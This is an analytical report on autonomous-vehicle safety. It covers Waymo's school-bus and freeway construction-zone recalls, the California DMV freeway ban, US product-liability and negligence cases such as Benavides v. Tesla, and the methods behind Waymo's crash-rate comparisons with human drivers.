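Under the federal Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that breach a federal safety standard or have a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety. Whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers at school buses does not decide whether a recall is required. Waymo left the spaces for a breached standard blank on the recall form, so its recall rests on a defect. A defect can lie in how a vehicle performs as well as in a broken part, so the Act can apply to a car that drives past a school bus even when no part is broken.

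NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that disobeying school bus laws may increase the risk of crashes and injuries. A traffic violation is therefore evidence of a possible defect, although NHTSA does not enforce Texas traffic law and still has to consider how dangerous the behaviour is. It asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would show how often the cars broke the law.

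Waymo noted in its recall report that no collision had occurred and that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. This is a reasonable point, but working sensors are not enough when a child comes out from behind a tall vehicle, as the Santa Monica collision showed six weeks later. The fault was also easy to correct, with less than three weeks between the decision and the last update, and a risk is harder to call reasonable when the company can remove it that quickly.

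Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. That comparison can help a company judge the size of a risk, but the Act sets no human benchmark. A car that illegally passed buses half as often as people do could still have a defect.

The federal vehicle standards would not have caught the problem. They cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance. A Jaguar I-Pace meets the same standards regardless of who or what is driving it. The closest thing to a driving test is the automatic emergency braking rule that NHTSA finalised in 2024, which checks whether a car brakes for a vehicle or a dummy pedestrian in its path, but no standard requires a car to recognise a school bus.

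Companies that want to build robotaxis without a steering wheel or mirrors may need an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. Neither an exemption nor full compliance shows how well a car drives.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued after the recall. By January 2026 Austin's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a 12 January incident with a quite different cause from the autumn ones.

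Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo driving along East Oltorf Street in Austin approached a bus picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, who can advise the car but does not drive it, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While the Waymo waited, another human driver went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, as did the driver behind it.

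Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. The Waymo did fairly well compared with those five, because it stopped and asked a remote assistant for advice. But a careful and competent driver would have stayed stopped, and so would the Waymo if nobody had answered. November's fix was meant to keep the software from deciding on its own to move, and it could do little about an assistant who misjudged what the camera showed. Any assessment of how well a robotaxi drives therefore has to include the people who advise it. California now requires remote assistants to be trained and to hold a driving licence, but a licence probably would not have prevented this mistake.

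On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those the company owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

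NHTSA's count shows that the software fix, along with whatever else Waymo changed, did not end the violations, but it does not show that the cars got worse or even failed to improve. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs through the rest of the school year, the period after the fix is several times longer, and most incidents would fall in it even if the weekly number had halved. The total number of incidents would help, but NHTSA treats it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

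Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations for that behaviour since March. This is some evidence of progress, particularly in Austin, where cameras on the buses record passing vehicles. The evidence is weaker for places without such cameras, and the period includes the summer holidays. As of early December, both the recall query and the NTSB's investigation appear to be open. The query could lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall.

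### Between the cones

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 and had to suspend them twice within a year. By the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the trouble started on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures.

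On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo again stopped freeway driving the next day. It found that the system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second fault resembles the one at the school buses, because in both cases the software put a usually sensible aim, avoiding a hazard or keeping out of a bus's way, ahead of a more important rule.

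Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks and give remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered them. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

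On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

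On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in the state, using a power to restrict permits that the agency had gained in April. The order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

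To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. As of 18 November, the DMV had set no date for a decision, and both the restriction and Waymo's wider pause appear to remain in place in early December.

### Acting before a collision

Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and were largely isolated. The DMV acted because it considered the cars dangerous even without a collision. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, says in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that they posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the November incidents came after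 earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

The absence of collisions is only weak evidence of safety. Waymo's recall report and the DMV's account of 5 November together describe 16 cars entering closed work zones. If one such entry in ten ended in a collision, the chance of 16 in a row without one would be 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19 per cent, so this record could easily occur even if the danger were severe. The evidence is weaker still because several of the cars entered the same closures on the same day, so the entries were not all independent.

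Waymo could fairly object that if its cars are kept off the freeway, some of its passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, a long ban might lead to more injuries than it prevents. This would be a strong argument against closing the whole service, but it is weaker against a restriction limited to the type of road where the fault occurs, especially after one fix did not prevent another incursion. A construction worker behind a row of cones also has little protection if a car comes through at freeway speed.

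The California DMV's order requires Waymo to show that its cars stay out of work zones before they return to the freeway without drivers, which the federal recall did not. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty airbag, an inspector can check that the new part is in the car. Waymo could show that every car had the new software, but only further driving could show whether the cars now stayed out of work zones. A year after Waymo installed its school bus fix, NHTSA is asking whether it worked, and the cars have been driving past schools in the meantime.

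### One driver in thousands of cars

Because Waymo's cars share software, one change to how they predicted traffic could produce the same mistake at school buses in both Atlanta and Austin. Seven human drivers might follow one another through a gap in the cones, but they would not all share the same flaw in how they learned to drive. In May 2026 Waymo reported another shared error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

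Shared software also has a great advantage, because a company can correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days in November 2025, and there is no equivalent way to correct the five people who drove past the bus on East Oltorf Street. But the August release that introduced the fault also spread through the fleet as an update. An update can correct every car only if the company has found the right cause, and the events of January and November suggest that Waymo had not found all the causes.

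A low average crash rate can hide this kind of error. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. Twelve citations over that distance is one every 1.5 million miles. That rate looks low because nearly all of those miles had no stopped school bus in them. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles, meets 1,000 stopped buses and illegally passes 50. It commits only one violation every 400,000 miles, but it illegally passes one in twenty of the stopped buses, and the rate per bus matters more for the safety of children at the stop.

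Even if a Waymo had hit a child while passing a school bus, the average would barely have changed. Companies reported 927 crashes involving self-driving cars to NHTSA in the year to June 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, so one more would have brought the total to 928.

Crash counts omit some failures, such as cars that stop in traffic without hitting anyone. When traffic lights went dark in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Waiting may well be the safest choice for a single car in doubt, but when hundreds of cars do so in one evening, they block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company clear the streets. The cars later completed their trips, and Waymo has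 since updated them to handle dark signals better.

The DMV used to learn of such stoppages from social media and the news. Since April its regulations have required companies to report "immobilizations", including how long each lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The last item should help reveal errors shared by a whole fleet. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues by itself would not count, so companies might not have to report many of the stoppages in another blackout like the one in December.

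## Crashes in court: negligent driver or defective product

Recalls and permit restrictions may prevent future crashes, but they don't compensate people whom a self-driving car has already injured. In the United States, those people usually have to sue. They can argue that someone was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would be, or that the car was a defective product. Their choice affects what they must prove, what the case costs, and whether the court compares the car with a human driver.

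### A motorcyclist in San Francisco

In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. *GM sued by motorcyclist injured in crash involving self-driving car* (Cook, 2018) reports that he sued General Motors the next month. According to Autofile's summary of the complaint, the backup driver, whose hands were off the wheel, told the car to change lanes, and Nilsson rode on once it had cleared his path. The car then veered back and knocked him down, injuring his neck and shoulder.

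Nilsson pleaded that the car itself had driven negligently. He did not need a theory about its software, because anyone who drives can understand that a driver who abandons a lane change should check that nobody has moved into the gap.

GM told reporters that "the motorcyclist merged into our lane before it was safe to do so", according to *Gm cruise automation self driving car crash lawsuit*. In its report to the California DMV, GM said the Bolt was re-centring itself in its lane at 12 mph, while Nilsson had just ridden between two lines of traffic and was going about 17 mph. Both sides were arguing about who had driven badly, much as they would have after a crash between two people.

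The parties settled in 2018, so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently or whether its manufacturer is liable if it does. Even a ruling for Nilsson might have left both questions open, because the court could have blamed the backup driver for not taking the wheel. That reasoning would not apply to a robotaxi with no backup driver.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict, but the car had a human driver. The facts below come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that sent the case to trial.

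On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road near his home. Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed, limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

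The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He settled separately with the Benavides family, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention more likely. Tesla told owners in the manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could switch it on elsewhere. In three months he had ignored the car's reminders to pay attention so often that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times. He could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

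Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) put its share of the compensation at $42.3 million, which implies total losses of about $128 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

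### Could a 2019 car have prevented it?

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber, a business federation, objects that such braking would also make cars stop for phantom threats and cause rear-end crashes.

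This argument is good on the braking but much weaker against blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit off highways, so the car could evidently distinguish highways from other roads. One of the plaintiffs' experts also proposed a longer lockout after repeated inattention, which would have required little if any new technology.

It is harder to show that either change would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. But under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause.

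A manufacturer has no duty to warn about an obvious danger. Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she did not consider that obvious enough to keep the question from a jury. She pointed to Tesla's marketing, citing the name "Autopilot", chief executive Elon Musk's claim that cars with the system were "safer than human drivers", and a safety report on Tesla's website. Tesla's surveys had found that many consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

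McGee did not need to have seen any of this, since the test concerns what an ordinary consumer would understand, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The plaintiffs' separate misrepresentation claim failed because, as bystanders, they had not relied on Tesla's statements themselves. They could still use the boast to show that drivers might misunderstand the danger.

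In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

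Tesla has support from the Chamber, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and three states. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. By Tesla's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $127 million.

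### Why the verdict leaves robotaxis open

The plaintiffs' case in *Benavides* was largely about how Tesla managed a human who was supposed to be supervising Autopilot, a role that no one has in a robotaxi. McGee was the driver, and he knew that the car would not stop for stop signs, so the jury did not have to decide whether Autopilot drove as well as a careful person.

A jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The Eleventh Circuit's decision will carry more weight, but it may concern only Florida's rules on design, warnings and punitive damages.

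The division of blame would also change. If an empty robotaxi had run the same stop sign and hit the same people, there would have been no driver to take 67 per cent of the blame, and the company could have faced the whole $128 million in compensation, even without a punitive award.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

Negligence and product claims both require an injury and a causal link. According to *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025), a negligence claim also requires a breach of a duty of care, while a product claim requires a defective technology.

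| | Negligent driving | Defective design |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The car did something a reasonable driver would not have done | The design was unreasonably dangerous |
| What the court compares it with | A reasonable person in the same situation | What consumers expect, or a safer design |
| Main evidence | Video, witnesses and traffic rules | Engineers, software records and test results |
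| Who pays | Unsettled when nobody is in the driver's seat | The manufacturer |

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the danger, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts judge the design by the technical knowledge that existed when the company made the product.

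A manufacturing defect, by contrast, is a flaw in one item that did not come out as its maker intended. The *Benavides* plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might qualify, but Bloom dismissed the claim because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design. Plaintiffs suing over robotaxis that share software will usually have the same difficulty, because a bad turn that every car in the fleet would make is part of the design.

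A company can also be negligent in how it makes a product. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* includes a New York case about a car that collapsed because one wheel was made of defective wood. A reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. Similarly, a plaintiff might claim that a robotaxi company released an update without testing it around school buses. But the plaintiff would need the company's internal records, so the claim could cost nearly as much as one about the design.

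### One cyclist, two claims

Suppose an empty robotaxi turns left in daylight in front of an oncoming cyclist who has the right of way. Its cameras show she was in plain view for four seconds. The crash breaks her wrist and costs her $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

To prove negligent driving, her lawyer plays the video and cites the rule on giving way. Koopman and Widen explain that American courts often treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself. We assume she also pays $10,000 for an expert to reconstruct the crash. If the court accepts that the company is responsible for the car's driving, she should win.

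To prove a design defect, a crash victim needs engineers to find out whether the software failed to see her, misjudged her speed or planned its turn badly. They must then propose a change that would have prevented the crash without causing others. If that costs $300,000, the claim is not worth bringing. Koopman and Widen want victims to be able to use ordinary negligence law because it is cheaper for routine crashes.

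According to Bloom's order, a plaintiff in Florida must prove a design defect with expert testimony. Under the consumer expectations test, it is therefore not enough to argue that anyone would expect a robotaxi to give way to a cyclist it can see. A Florida presumption can help plaintiffs by allowing jurors to infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded.

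A person suing a driver may not get the same help. A Florida appeals panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist because the judge had told jurors they could infer that the motorcyclist was negligent unless he proved otherwise, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*. A defect claim could therefore be easier when a car plainly malfunctions. Whether the presumption would cover the left turn is less clear, because the software may have worked as designed.

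Now suppose the cyclist comes out from behind a parked van less than a second before the impact, and her injuries require $2 million of care. No attentive human could have stopped in time. As in the Santa Monica collision, her lawyer might argue that a careful driver would have approached more slowly. But the negligence claim fails if the speed was reasonable.

She could still win a defect claim. If rival robotaxis carried a sensor that would have detected her in time, and this company left it off to save money, she could point to that sensor as a reasonable alternative design. With $2 million at stake, it would make sense to pay engineers to support her claim. Product law can therefore require a self-driving car to perform better than a human could, but the expense of engineers makes a defect claim a poor way to recover the cost of a broken wrist.

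### Humans, other machines or the whole fleet

Legal scholars disagree about what a court should compare the car with. Koopman and Widen would apply the human driver's duty of care to the computer and keep product liability as well. Sartor and colleagues reach a similar standard, although they note that negligence describes a state of mind that only people can have. They argue that when a machine takes over a human's task, people can reasonably expect it to be as safe as a human taking due care.

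Their approach works well for the left turn, because jurors know what a driver should do when a cyclist is coming. It doesn't help the cyclist behind the van, because it never requires the car to do better than a human driver.

Law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes in *Reasonable AI* (2025) that courts compare an AI system with both humans and other AI systems. Comparing it with other systems would help the cyclist behind the van if rival self-driving cars could have stopped. It would also raise the standard as the technology improved, without legislators having to choose a new number.

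Comparing one company's self-driving cars with another's can be difficult and expensive. Few companies run robotaxis, and they guard their data closely. A court would also have to decide which rivals count, and whether to use the software they had on the day of the crash or a later version. If every company's cars made the same dangerous left turn, comparing them only with each other would excuse them all, so the human driver has to remain the minimum standard.

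Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, would judge the design by the performance of the whole fleet. This fits the technology in one respect, because thousands of cars with the same software are in effect one driver with a very long record. A company could also tell before a crash whether its design was likely to pass. But the cyclist in the left-turn case would have a weak claim under this approach, because the fleet's record could be excellent even though the car drove straight into her path.

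In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) doubts that new technology usually needs new law. He argues that general principles such as compensation for harm adapt better than specialised statutes, which go out of date and which large companies help to shape. Nilsson's complaint partly supports him, because it easily applied an old idea to a new kind of driver. But courts could take years to agree on who is legally responsible for an empty car's driving, while a legislature could settle the question in one sentence, as Texas has done for traffic tickets.

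### Does a good average excuse a bad turn?

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes over 50 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet causes 40. In five of those 40, the car turned in front of someone any attentive driver would have seen. The fleet is much safer than the human drivers, but that does not make those five turns any more careful. A human driver's good record might reduce the punishment, as Koopman and Widen note, but it would not change the finding of guilt.

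Companies object that paying for such errors discourages a technology that prevents more injuries than it causes. The Chamber calls large awards of this kind an "innovation tax". In the example, though, paying the five victims $200,000 each would cost $1 million, or two cents a mile. The company already benefits from its good average, because it faces claims from at most 40 crashes, while a taxi firm with human drivers might face claims from 100.

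The objection is stronger against punitive damages. A $200 million award spread over the same 50 million miles would cost $4 a mile, which could end the service and put its passengers back in more dangerous cars. A good record is a fair reason not to punish a company for an error it could not have known about. The case for punishment is much stronger if the company knew that its cars turned in front of cyclists and did not change the software.

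Sometimes the company may also be unable to fix the turn without causing other crashes. Suppose waiting longer at junctions would prevent five collisions with cyclists but lead to ten injuries in rear-end crashes. Under Geistfeld's approach, the company should leave the design alone, which is sensible. The five cyclists should still receive compensation, because they would be injured as a result of a choice that made everyone else safer.

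### Paying without proof of bad driving

Some countries avoid much of this argument by requiring compensation even if nobody can show that the car drove badly. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people for injuries that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. A policy can limit this cover if the accident resulted from unauthorised software changes or a failure to install a required update (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*).

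The cyclist in the left-turn case would need only to prove that the robotaxi caused her injury. The cyclist behind the van might face an argument that she caused the crash herself, and could lose part of her compensation if she was careless. Neither would need an engineer to explain the software. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the dispute about defects would be between two companies that can afford experts. The scheme has no practical effect yet, because the minister has not authorised any car to drive itself.

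German law holds the vehicle's keeper liable, meaning the person or company that runs it for their own use and at their own expense. The keeper must pay for injuries the vehicle causes in operation even if nobody was at fault, unless an extraordinary outside event (force majeure) caused them. A robotaxi's keeper would normally be the company operating it. Singh and Singh give 10 million euros as the maximum liability for harm involving automated driving. That is more than enough for either cyclist, but it would cover less than a tenth of the losses in *Benavides*.

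The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, goes less far. Victims must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects in later updates.

It also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the vehicle rules require a car to drive at least as well as a careful human, a cyclist who shows that it did not may therefore be able to establish a defect without explaining what was wrong with the software. The company could still rebut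 the presumption, but it would have to pay for the engineers needed to do so.

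## Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with human drivers

Waymo's main safety claim is about average crash rates, whereas a court judges one collision at a time. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, with no human behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

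Waymo's safety page gives both the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the crash counts. It lists 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. Human drivers would therefore have had 58 such crashes (55 ÷ 0.948), and Waymo had 3.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
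| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The table includes every crash of each kind, regardless of who was at fault. The results have also been steady. Three months earlier, at 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 per cent for the first three rows.

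### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count, but estimating how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance depends on several choices, which Waymo's researchers set out in peer-reviewed papers. The best known is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who in 2025 compared 56.7 million rider-only miles, driven up to January of that year, with human driving. They sorted the crashes into eleven types, such as collisions at intersections or with cyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

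Federal rules have required Waymo to report even tiny contacts, while human drivers often leave after a scrape without calling the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Kusano and colleagues therefore focused on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which people are more likely to report.

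NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo's benchmark counts 100 for every 68 in police records. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 per cent fewer. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

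The researchers also use police records and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They then adjust for where Waymo's cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate would be 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 75 per cent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 3.25, which human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way.

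Finally, Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes, on both sides of the comparison because one crash can involve several vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits a human driver's car has the same crash rate as each of them. Dividing the number of American crashes by the number of miles driven gives a human rate that is almost half what it should be.

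### The 85 per cent figure

Kusano and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's current human benchmark is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, or about 12 over that distance, and a cut of 85 per cent leaves about 2. If Waymo's cars had exactly 2, the expected number would have been about 13. The small difference probably comes from the mix of cities.

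A result based on two crashes is sensitive to chance. If crashes happen independently, a fleet whose true average was anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2 crashes over this distance could plausibly have had two. That range is 44 to 98 per cent below the 13 expected crashes. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

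The newer data give a much narrower range. The same calculation for 3 crashes against 58 gives a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent, so the headline figure from 2025 is now at the low end of that range. The count could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only after a police report confirms its severity, and marks the others as unknown. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 per cent.

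### Checks by insurers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) assessed incidents without relying on Waymo's definitions. The study was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and covered 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors and the fame of the company. They answered yes or maybe for 64 incidents involving Waymo's cars without a driver.

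Those Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles and been in 64 police-reported crashes. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 such crashes per million miles, or 203 over the same distance. Waymo therefore had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The human average gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little, but weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage only changes the 68 per cent figure to 67 per cent.

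The method relies on judgment, and many of the written accounts lacked detail. The researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes to try to err against Waymo. They may have counted too many crashes, since records showed police involvement in only 68 per cent of those they had judged clearly reportable. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Even if all seven are added to Waymo's injury crashes and no unknown cases are added to the human ones, the reduction is still about 72 per cent.

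The two methods disagree most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there and about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The difference in estimated human crash rates explains this gap better than Waymo's own crash rate does. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues estimate about 1.3.

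Teoh and colleagues calculated the human crash rate across the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the places where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because driving in the city centre is more dangerous than driving in the suburbs. But the weighting affects the result so much here that outsiders should check it, and Waymo publishes the data they would need. With Teoh and colleagues' lower human rate and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's current crash rate in San Francisco would be about 64 per cent below the human rate. Waymo would still do well, but its rate would be more than a third of the human rate, instead of the tenth it gets with its own benchmark.

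Insurance claims provide a different check because they do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Swiss Re supplied the human claims data, and Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. These claims come closer to measuring fault than a count of all crashes does, because other people make them against the party they consider liable.

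The Swiss Re study also tested whether Waymo benefited from having newer cars. Compared only with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The newer human-driven cars had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent fewer claims than the average car, so modern safety equipment can explain only a little of Waymo's advantage.

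Neither study is fully independent of Waymo. Waymo researchers co-wrote the Swiss Re study. Teoh and colleagues chose their own method, but they used Waymo's own crash reports and the mileage it chose to publish. Waymo has a legal duty to report its crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if it leaves any out. There was no national duty to report mileage, and if the published mileage were twice the true figure, every crash rate would be half its true value. Nothing suggests that Waymo has overstated its mileage. California's new quarterly mileage reports should make the figures easier to check.

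*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem because it does not use mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars' crashes with the mix in human drivers' crashes. If a company had simply exaggerated its mileage, all types of crash would appear to fall by the same proportion, and the mix would look like the human one. The paper finds instead that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This supports the pattern of Waymo's results, but it cannot establish how large the reductions are.

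### Better than average, or better than careful?

Teoh and colleagues state that beating the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because that average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) goes further and calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard".

Waymo replies that it wants to know what effect its cars have on today's roads, where some people drive drunk. It also points to the lack of mileage figures for sober and attentive drivers, which will also hamper comparisons under Principle 10 of the British draft. Both replies are reasonable, but the first concerns public health rather than whether Waymo drives as well as a careful and competent person.

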